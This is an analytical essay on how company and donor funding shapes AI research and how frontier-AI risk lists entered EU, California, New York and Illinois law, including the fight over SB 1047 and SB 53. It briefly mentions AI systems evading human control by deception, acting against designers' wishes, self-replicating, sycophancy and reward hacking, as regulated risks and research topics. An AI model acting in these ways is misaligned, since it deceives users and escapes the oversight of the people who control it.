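The choice of statistical standard also affects which results count as significant. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. A study of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside academics found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, so they did not count the effect as significant, though it would have passed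 the test used for well-being. The correction is good practice, and the two studies had different teams, so this does not show that anyone meant to hide a harm. But a literature that tests harms more strictly than benefits will make a product look better than it is.

Companies also help pay for the conferences where researchers present their work. There is less evidence about how this funding affects AI research. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis that linked corporate influence to conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. A clearer example comes from medicine, where an industry conference helped spread a dangerous mistake.

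### Industrial selection

Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard used death as the main outcome, which meant following patients for years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. According to Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), drug companies sought out researchers who used the quicker method. When manufacturers held a conference on how American regulators should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them.

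The quick method gradually became standard, even among scientists without industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before any company paid him. Winkle lost his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. A company doesn't need to change anyone's mind if it can find researchers who already prefer a method that suits it and help them do more research.

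Suppose 30 honest labs measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and the true rate is 10%. Half ask single questions and find 6%, while the others hold long conversations and find 14%. Each lab publishes one study a year, so the average finding is correct. The chatbot's maker then gives each single-question lab enough money to publish two studies a year. New researchers mostly learn their methods from productive labs, so the share of each generation using a method matches that method's share of the previous generation's studies.

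| Period | Labs using single questions / long conversations | Studies per year, in the same order | Average finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 10% |
| First funded generation | 15 / 15 | 30 / 15 | 8.7% |
| Second | 20 / 10 | 40 / 10 | 7.6% |
| Third | 24 / 6 | 48 / 6 | 6.9% |

No lab misreported anything or changed its method to please the company, yet the chatbot now looks almost a third safer. If all the labs had used the same method, the company would have had no lab to favor, and the average would not have changed. A careful reviewer could still get the right answer by averaging the studies within each method and then averaging the two results, but only if the reviewer notices that the methods differ and some labs keep testing with long conversations.

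Holman and Bruner's own, more elaborate model simulates 20 researchers who compare two treatments, share their results and keep testing whichever looks better. One treatment works 50% of the time and the other 45%, but each researcher's method raises or lowers these rates somewhat. The company funds anyone whose method favors the worse treatment by more than three percentage points. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. Large differences in method also misled groups that had no company funding.

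Public money does not necessarily correct the bias. Suppose a government agency pays for 15 more studies in the first funded generation of the chatbot example and gives them to the labs that publish most. Those are all labs the company already supports, so the average finding falls from 8.7% to 8%. If the agency ignored company-funded work when it judged the labs, all 30 labs would look equally productive. If it then divided the money equally between the two methods, the average would rise to 9%. Holman and Bruner found a similar result in their simulations, and they note that many industry-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also held government grants.

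The model shows that a field of honest researchers can reach a biased conclusion, but not that AI research has done so. That would require a company to know which methods favour it, and other researchers to be influenced by the sheer number of studies. Both seem plausible in AI safety testing, where people still disagree about methods and a company can try several on its own AI model before it funds anyone.

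### What the measurements show

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models but write a small share of the papers. The *AI Index* counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, or 91.6% of the total, and one from a university. Most of the others were collaborations between companies and universities. Among AI papers from 2024 with known author affiliations, companies produced 11.5% and universities 68.1%. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023), as cited by Aitken and colleagues, found that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

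Paper counts measure industry's presence in research and are a misleading guide to its influence. According to Stanford HAI, the number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, while companies built more of the models that other researchers study. One possible reason for the fall is that companies now publish less of their best work. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's public papers between 2023 and 2024 and suggest that competition may be part of the cause.

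Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at funding instead of employment. They searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share with such funding reached 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. Papers from 2018 to 2022 with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

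Funding may not be the cause of this large gap in citations. Companies can fund researchers who would be cited often anyway, and they release tools that thousands of papers then have to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of only 0.133 between type of funding and citations. They say this means funding explains 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

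The study's results count against its title's claim that company-funded papers are more insular. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average paper cited them, but publicly funded and unfunded papers showed a stronger preference for citing their own groups. The study is good evidence that company-funded research is present in the field and gets attention from other researchers. It does not test whether company money changed anyone's findings.

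Strauss and colleagues come closer to the question of topics. They compared generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. A larger share of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, 16% against 12%. The companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product. They found such words in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Some of the individual topics differed more, as these counts show, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions:

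| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Company papers were about a third as likely as university papers to deal with misinformation, but twice as likely to deal with coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Paying customers notice those faults, so a commercial motive can increase attention to a risk as well as reduce it. Universities, like companies, published very little on persuasion and addiction, although they had no product to protect. One likely reason is that only the companies have records of what people say to chatbots.

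This is fair evidence that companies and universities choose different topics, but weaker evidence about why, and it provides no evidence about the conclusions they reach. The keyword search misses papers that use other terms, and the study left out the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Its data end well before the incidents of 2026, so the companies' priorities may have changed since.

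*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in topics in social media research. The study checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals for recent links between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, counting jobs, grants and joint papers. It found that 49% of the papers had a link that the journals' rules would require authors to disclose, but readers could find one in only 20%. The 2024 appeal for evidence-based AI policy similarly left business ties unlisted.

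These links were concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all years of company support. Links were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that funding caused it. They also define links broadly, so a single paper written with a Google employee counts. Their estimate that about 80% of the papers had a link through an author, editor or reviewer is less certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who gave their names.

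None of these studies compares what company-funded and independent researchers conclude about the same AI risk, but such comparisons exist for other industries. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite reviews showing that drug studies funded by manufacturers report more favorable results, and that scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Industry funding probably affects conclusions about AI risk too, but figures on citations or topics can't prove that it does.

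### The case for company research

Company researchers have found and published serious flaws in their own models. Strauss and colleagues, who criticize the industry, mention Anthropic's papers on sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Anthropic has also described how criminals used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. In the heart-drug case, many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger.

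Some company research would be very hard to do elsewhere, since outsiders lack access to unreleased models and customers' conversations. Companies also produce resources that other researchers need. In the sample that Aitken and colleagues studied, 16 of the 27 new datasets came from papers with at least one company author. However, code was available for 75% of these papers, compared with 94% of purely academic ones.

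These examples show that companies do publish some unfavourable findings. But a company has less to fear from a flaw it expects to fix than from one that is part of how it makes money. Sycophancy may be partly both, since users often like flattery.

At present, only companies have the resources for this research, partly because they decide who else gets access. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies open some of their usage records in stages. Approved academics would see limited samples with privacy protections, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. That would let outsiders study persuasion or bad medical advice without taking a company's money or asking it to approve the question. It would not give them the computing power to train a leading model, but many of the neglected topics don't require that.

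### Philanthropic funders

Private donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe can shape research in the same ways. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes how a community formed around concern for the distant future and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The community spread its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same circle and end up building language models at a company. In 2022 much of the new money came from the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

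Other donors still spend heavily. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by an employee of the funder Coefficient Giving, says that the team that brings people into the field gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That team is one of the organisation's three main ones working on AI risk. A grant that starts someone's career may matter more than one that pays for a single paper, because that person goes on to choose many projects and train others.

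Critics think this distorts the field. Gebru, who had left Google, argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda. A scholarly chapter, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, finds that these donors favour technical problems over social ones, and describes a tension between making AI safer and helping leading labs build more capable systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which helped them escape some of academia's faults but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

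Industrial selection does not require a profit motive. If a foundation in the chatbot example gave the same support to the labs that hold long conversations, the average finding would rise from 10% to 13.1% by the third generation, and the chatbot would look more dangerous than it is. The foundation might believe it was funding the best work. Having no product to sell removes one reason for bias, but a strong conviction about the answer can affect the choice of grants just as much.

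The evidence about philanthropy is thinner than the evidence about companies. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes one community closely but deliberately leaves out its rivals, so it can't show whether AI ethics researchers recruit and fund one another similarly. It shows that donors are present in the community and explains how they could influence topics, but it doesn't measure whether grants changed anyone's conclusions. The community's critics and allies have commitments too. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of a journal issue on the same theme argue that a few wealthy industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say in print. Strauss and colleagues themselves had funding from three foundations.

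Companies and philanthropic donors may often favour the same research topics, though their money could offset each other's influence if they favoured opposite answers. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk for the emphasis on a model's inner character over what happens when hospitals, banks and teenagers use it. That research gives a company a more reliable product and gives a donor who fears a rogue AI some hope of preventing one. Both have less reason to pay for a study of chatbots that keep lonely people talking.

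## How company risk lists entered law

Lawmaking leaves a record of drafts, letters and amendments, so company influence is easier to trace in law than in research. California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic AI risk in almost the same words. They define it as mass casualties or huge damage from a model that helps with weapons, carries out cyberattacks or crimes without supervision, or escapes control. AI companies had published similar lists before any of these laws existed. This suggests that the companies supplied the list, but companies and lawmakers might also have taken it from someone else.

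### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It dealt with two routes to catastrophe, which were that people might misuse a model, for example to make a biological weapon, or that the model might act on its own against its designers' wishes. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, left out persuasion and added the automation of AI research.

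None of the three frameworks covered discrimination, lost jobs or damage to the environment. Yet in July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all promised the White House to test their models for bias and discrimination, as well as for help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. A company can reasonably deal with bias in a separate policy, since a framework is meant for dangers grave enough to stop work on a model. But later law resembles the frameworks' narrower lists more closely than it resembles the White House promises.

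Governments also wrote lists of AI risks in 2023. President Biden's executive order of 30 October told developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It described dangerous models as those that could help non-experts build CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control by deception. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for that autumn's international AI safety summit, covered a wider range of risks, including bias and labour market disruption. Its reviewers included Bengio and Narayanan, who disagree about most of these issues. The paper called for more research and proposed no rules, so the government had less reason to leave risks out.

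Within two years the industry had settled on a short list of threats. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, counted CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour as matters of consensus.

### From Seoul to the European code

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris. Each company would define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The commitments let the companies set these thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". They did not list the risks, but the next day ministers from more than two dozen countries gave examples,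 including help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

The European Union made the same idea more binding. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice sets out how. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but following it is the simplest way to show they comply with the Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in the consultation, and model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

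The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among six kinds of systemic risk. The final version of July 2025 specifies four, which Chin gives as cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) says that the Code got weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. That is roughly right about discrimination. A company that signs must always assess the four specified risks. It must also consider risks to fundamental rights when it looks for further systemic risks, and the Code mentions discrimination and the environment as examples, but the company decides for itself whether any of these applies to its model.

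Company influence alone does not easily explain why the Code lists harmful manipulation. In April 2025, three months before the final Code was published, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, two months after the Code, so Europe may have influenced the companies on this risk.

### The fight over SB 1047

California had tried to regulate the same dangers much more strictly a year earlier. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the law that eventually passed, also describes the failed bill, SB 1047. That bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the whole system down, hire outside auditors and hold back any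 model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train such a model.

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. His office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, said the bill targeted automated crime, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. It also said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

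Most of those companies did not want their commitments codified. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that CBRN threats were a matter of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It suggested that states could deal with hiring bias and deepfakes instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also sent letters, and Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

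Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, environmental effects and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that the standard tests developers would need did not exist yet. She predicted that firms would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them, and that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, but Lofgren and several colleagues told the Assembly's speaker in another letter that "substantial problems" remained (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

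Trade associations and free-market groups, including the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, asked the governor to veto the bill in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, had also publicly criticised the bill. Bengio (2024) answered her in Fortune, calling the bill a light and measured first step.

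Bengio had already signed a letter to state leaders with Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not create a licensing regime. In September, more than a hundred employees of frontier AI companies backed the bill, some against their employer's position. They thought the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and power grids easier to attack. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, and the head of legal affairs at Musk's xAI among the signatories. The bill also had supporters beyond people who worry about superintelligence, including large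 unions, Hollywood artists and the National Organization for Women.

Anthropic, which was somewhere between the two sides, first offered its support only if Wiener changed the bill. He made many of the changes, including removing a proposed state division for frontier models and narrowing the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It argued that catastrophic risks were the most serious AI risks and the ones the market was least likely to deal with. If Newsom signed, it wanted the state to keep "a laser focus on catastrophic risks" and resist using the law for unrelated goals. At least one company therefore asked for a narrow list, but the bill had been narrow from the start.

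### The veto and the expert group

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too broad, because it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous thirty days that addressed "specific, known risks" from present harms.

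Newsom then asked three people to lead a group of experts on frontier models: Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed the vetoed bill and had business ties, so the choice favoured caution about regulation. Even so, the group's June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation. It also argued that AI companies should open their risk assessments to outsiders because frontier labs "possess the most holistic information" about their models, and it supported this with the history of tobacco companies hiding what they knew.

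The report advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what already exists, and the Assembly committee's analysis uses that advice to justify the choice of risks in SB 53. The analysis argues that a search engine can point someone to the deadliest germs, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide that person through making one. Large cyberattacks used to require a skilled programmer, but a model can now write the malicious code and find the weak points. This is a good argument for including weapons and cyberattacks, but it doesn't justify leaving out discrimination, since nobody had shown that AI adds no discrimination beyond that of human recruiters.

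### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, passed the Senate 37 to 0, compared with 29 to 9 for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. By then it contained few of the first bill's mandates.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Protocols before training, including a full shutdown capability | Published framework describing the company's own approach |
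| Dangerous models | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing emergency office and attorney general |
| Computing clusters | Had to check customers' plans | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but not contractors |
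| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $20 million for a model that cost $200 million in computing power to train. Under SB 53, it is $1 million. That is less than a day's revenue even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that counts as a large developer.

Some of this weakening happened while SB 53 was before the legislature. Lawmakers removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. The committee says these changes addressed "opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted further changes. They complained about the cost of paperwork errors and the risk to trade secrets. They also wanted the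 law to cover small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek in China, and quoted the expert group's warning against thresholds based on company size. None of the objections the committee quotes concerned the list of risks.

Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53 still relies on the 10^26 threshold and still applies regardless of whether people use a model for critical decisions. It does meet his demand for adaptability, because a state department must review some of its definitions every year. But the most obvious difference is that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions, whereas SB 1047 could have stopped them from releasing a model.

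The legislature acknowledged that the law's main requirement, a safety framework, came from industry. In findings printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it wrote that major developers have already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. Anthropic told lawmakers that the bill would formalise what it and many rivals already did. Each framework must also explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so if the leading firms agree on new practices, those practices acquire some legal weight without another vote.

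### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law, and had defined the harm differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with 50 deaths or $1 billion in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

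Much of the amended RAISE Act comes from California's law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators replaced New York's term for the harm with "catastrophic risk" and adopted California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also gave up fines much higher than California's, up to $10 million for a first violation, but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

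Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. Illinois left California's list of risks almost unchanged, but it required independent safety audits of frontier developers, a safeguard that California had dropped twice. It was the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audits annually from 2028, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the company, and bars the company from making payment depend on the result.

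### Where discrimination, jobs and the environment went

| Document | Severe risks it names | Discrimination, jobs and the environment |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication | Bias and discrimination included |
| Anthropic's framework, September 2023 | Misuse, such as biological weapons; destructive autonomous action | Absent |
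| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | Absent |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Left to each company |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Discrimination and the environment are examples to consider; other parts of the AI Act cover hiring and energy use |
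| SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Outside the definition; separate laws cover some cases |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315, July 2026 | Almost the same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and only if the model contributes to it in one of the listed ways. A hiring program used by thousands of employers could wrongly reject 200,000 women and cost them $3 billion in wages without meeting this definition. Nobody would have died, lost wages probably don't count as damage to property, and thousands of separate rejections are not obviously one incident. Even if a court interpreted those requirements generously, discrimination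 is not among the listed crimes. Pollution from a data centre also falls outside the definition, because the model itself is not doing anything on the list.

California's legislators were aware of these harms. The committee wrote in its analysis that bias, environmental damage and the displacement of workers have already had real effects, and called loss of control and mass harm by malicious users "more speculative". The law covers the second group. The committee's reason, taken from an international report that Bengio led, is that if AI's abilities jump suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to prevent the harm. That is a defensible reason for a law that mainly produces information. SB 53 mentions labour and the environment only in its plan for a public computing cluster, which is supposed to be "equitable, and sustainable". Unions get three of the fourteen seats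 on the body that designs the cluster.

Separate laws can suit discrimination better. The employer decides how to use a hiring program and can compare whom it accepts and rejects, so a rule for employers may do more than a rule for the underlying model's developer. The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as a high-risk use and puts duties on both its makers and its users. California's civil rights rules have covered automated hiring decisions since October 2025, and Illinois has banned employers from using AI that discriminates since January 2026. But leaving a harm to a separate law only works if that law passes. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. There is even less protection from environmental harm. European developers must document how much energy their models use, but the three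 state laws contain no similar duty.

### Why the lists look alike

Lobbying clearly affected how strict these laws are. Anthropic's amendments softened SB 1047, and lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns before passing it. There is less evidence of lobbying over which risks the laws cover. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 although it covered risks close to those in their own frameworks, and OpenAI suggested that the state regulate hiring bias instead. OpenAI may have preferred rules on bias because employers would bear more of the cost, but it was not asking California for a law about weapons. Birhane and colleagues see the European Code as part of a wider pattern of industry interference, but they say their study of 100 news articles, which catalogues methods of influence, does not try to measure how much capture occurs.

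A company doesn't have to lobby for a risk list if lawmakers start from its documents. This is agenda-setting, and it leaves fewer traces than an amendment. The findings in SB 53 and Wiener's promise to codify existing commitments are fairly good evidence of it, although both concern the duty to have a framework more than which dangers to list.

The dangers on these lists may well have come from outside safety researchers, who had written about AI-designed weapons and loss of control for years before the first framework. In May 2023, a group from universities, nonprofits, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published a list of abilities to test for, which included cyberattacks, manipulation, help with weapons and self-replication. Anthropic credited some of the ideas behind its first policy to the nonprofit now called METR. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped to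 draft SB 1047, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups for the European Code. The companies and the legislators could therefore have got similar lists from the same people. The influence of outside researchers is hard to separate from that of the companies, because many of those people have worked for the companies and company staff helped to write the 2023 list.

Governments also had their own reasons to choose these dangers. Officials were planning for CBRN attacks long before chatbots existed, and they already had agencies, budgets and secrecy rules for them. Biden's executive order grouped CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control before OpenAI published a framework, and SB 53 uses both that grouping and the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency agencies, as they might for a chemical spill. New York sends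 them to its financial regulator, so the habits of security officials are only part of the explanation. Those habits also explain the focus on weapons better than the focus on models evading control, a fear that came mainly from AI researchers.

The best explanation for what happened after California passed its law is that other states copied it. New York gave up its own definition, and Illinois changed the duties but kept the definition. States have good reasons to copy, because companies can then follow one set of terms everywhere and legislators can point to a text that has already passed despite opposition. Copying can't explain where California's list came from, but it does make the first successful law more important, which gives companies and advocates more reason to concentrate on whichever state goes first.

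The documents suggest that safety researchers, some of whom worked at the companies, had the most influence over which risks were chosen, that governments found those risks easy to accept, and that companies had the most influence over what the laws require. The omission of discrimination does not prove that companies controlled the choice of risks. Many safety researchers also ranked it below catastrophe, and some of the politicians who complained about its absence opposed the bill altogether.

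### Who can rewrite the lists

A company can change its own framework whenever it likes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, the best-known promise in the policy that had started the practice. Five months earlier, in its letter supporting SB 53, it had warned that without the law, labs might face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic made the change, and did not prohibit it. A large developer that makes a material change to the framework the law requires must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, so it can remove a promise it expects to break.

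Some freedom to revise risk lists is sensible, and Google DeepMind used it to add a risk. In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had argued for flexible rules because methods of reducing risk were changing quickly. The company also predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were clearer. The two-year mark was August 2026.

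The list of risks in SB 53 is harder to change than the companies' promises. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the list, so the legislature would have to reopen it on its own initiative.

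## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from ordinary persuasion

Before California passed SB 53, lawmakers dropped the bill's audits and cut its fines to meet opponents' concerns. A critic of the AI industry might call this regulatory capture, while a company might call it consultation. Companies are entitled to argue for the laws they want, and legislators who refused to listen would probably write worse ones. "Capture" therefore has to mean more than a company getting what it asked for.

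### Lobbying, information capture and cultural capture

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade officials. It often fails, and sometimes it succeeds because the lobbyist is right, for instance about a deadline that nobody could meet. Capture is an outcome, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines as an industry intentionally and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The industry may get strict rules that keep out competitors, or weak rules that save it money. Sacks accuses Anthropic of pursuing the first kind of capture, while many other critics of AI companies worry about the second.

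In the traditional account, officials give way out of self-interest. A regulator may hope for a better-paid job in the industry, or an agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises. Industry also finds it easier to organise. The usual explanation, summarised by Engstrom (2013), is that some groups have much more at stake than others. A rule that costs five companies $100 million each gives them all a reason to hire lobbyists, but few people would travel to a hearing to defend a rule that saves them $2 a year.

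In information capture, companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the information they supply, without needing bribes or job offers. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blamed Congress and the courts for failing to make anyone filter the material that reaches American agencies. An agency has to consider every submission, so participants have good reason to send too much. Wagner argued that as the details pile up, only well-informed insiders can still follow the decision. Suppose an agency with three engineers proposes a safety test for chatbots and receives 9,000 pages of technical objections. A consumer group with one volunteer can't check them, and the engineers may concede points they have no time to examine. A company can also gain control with very little information if nobody else has it, such as figures for the computing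 power used in training.

Cultural capture works through the people officials trust and admire. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators are more likely to accept a view from someone they see as part of their own group, higher in status, or in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, even though the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff of a new consumer protection agency. An employee of the agency that supervised the bank told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

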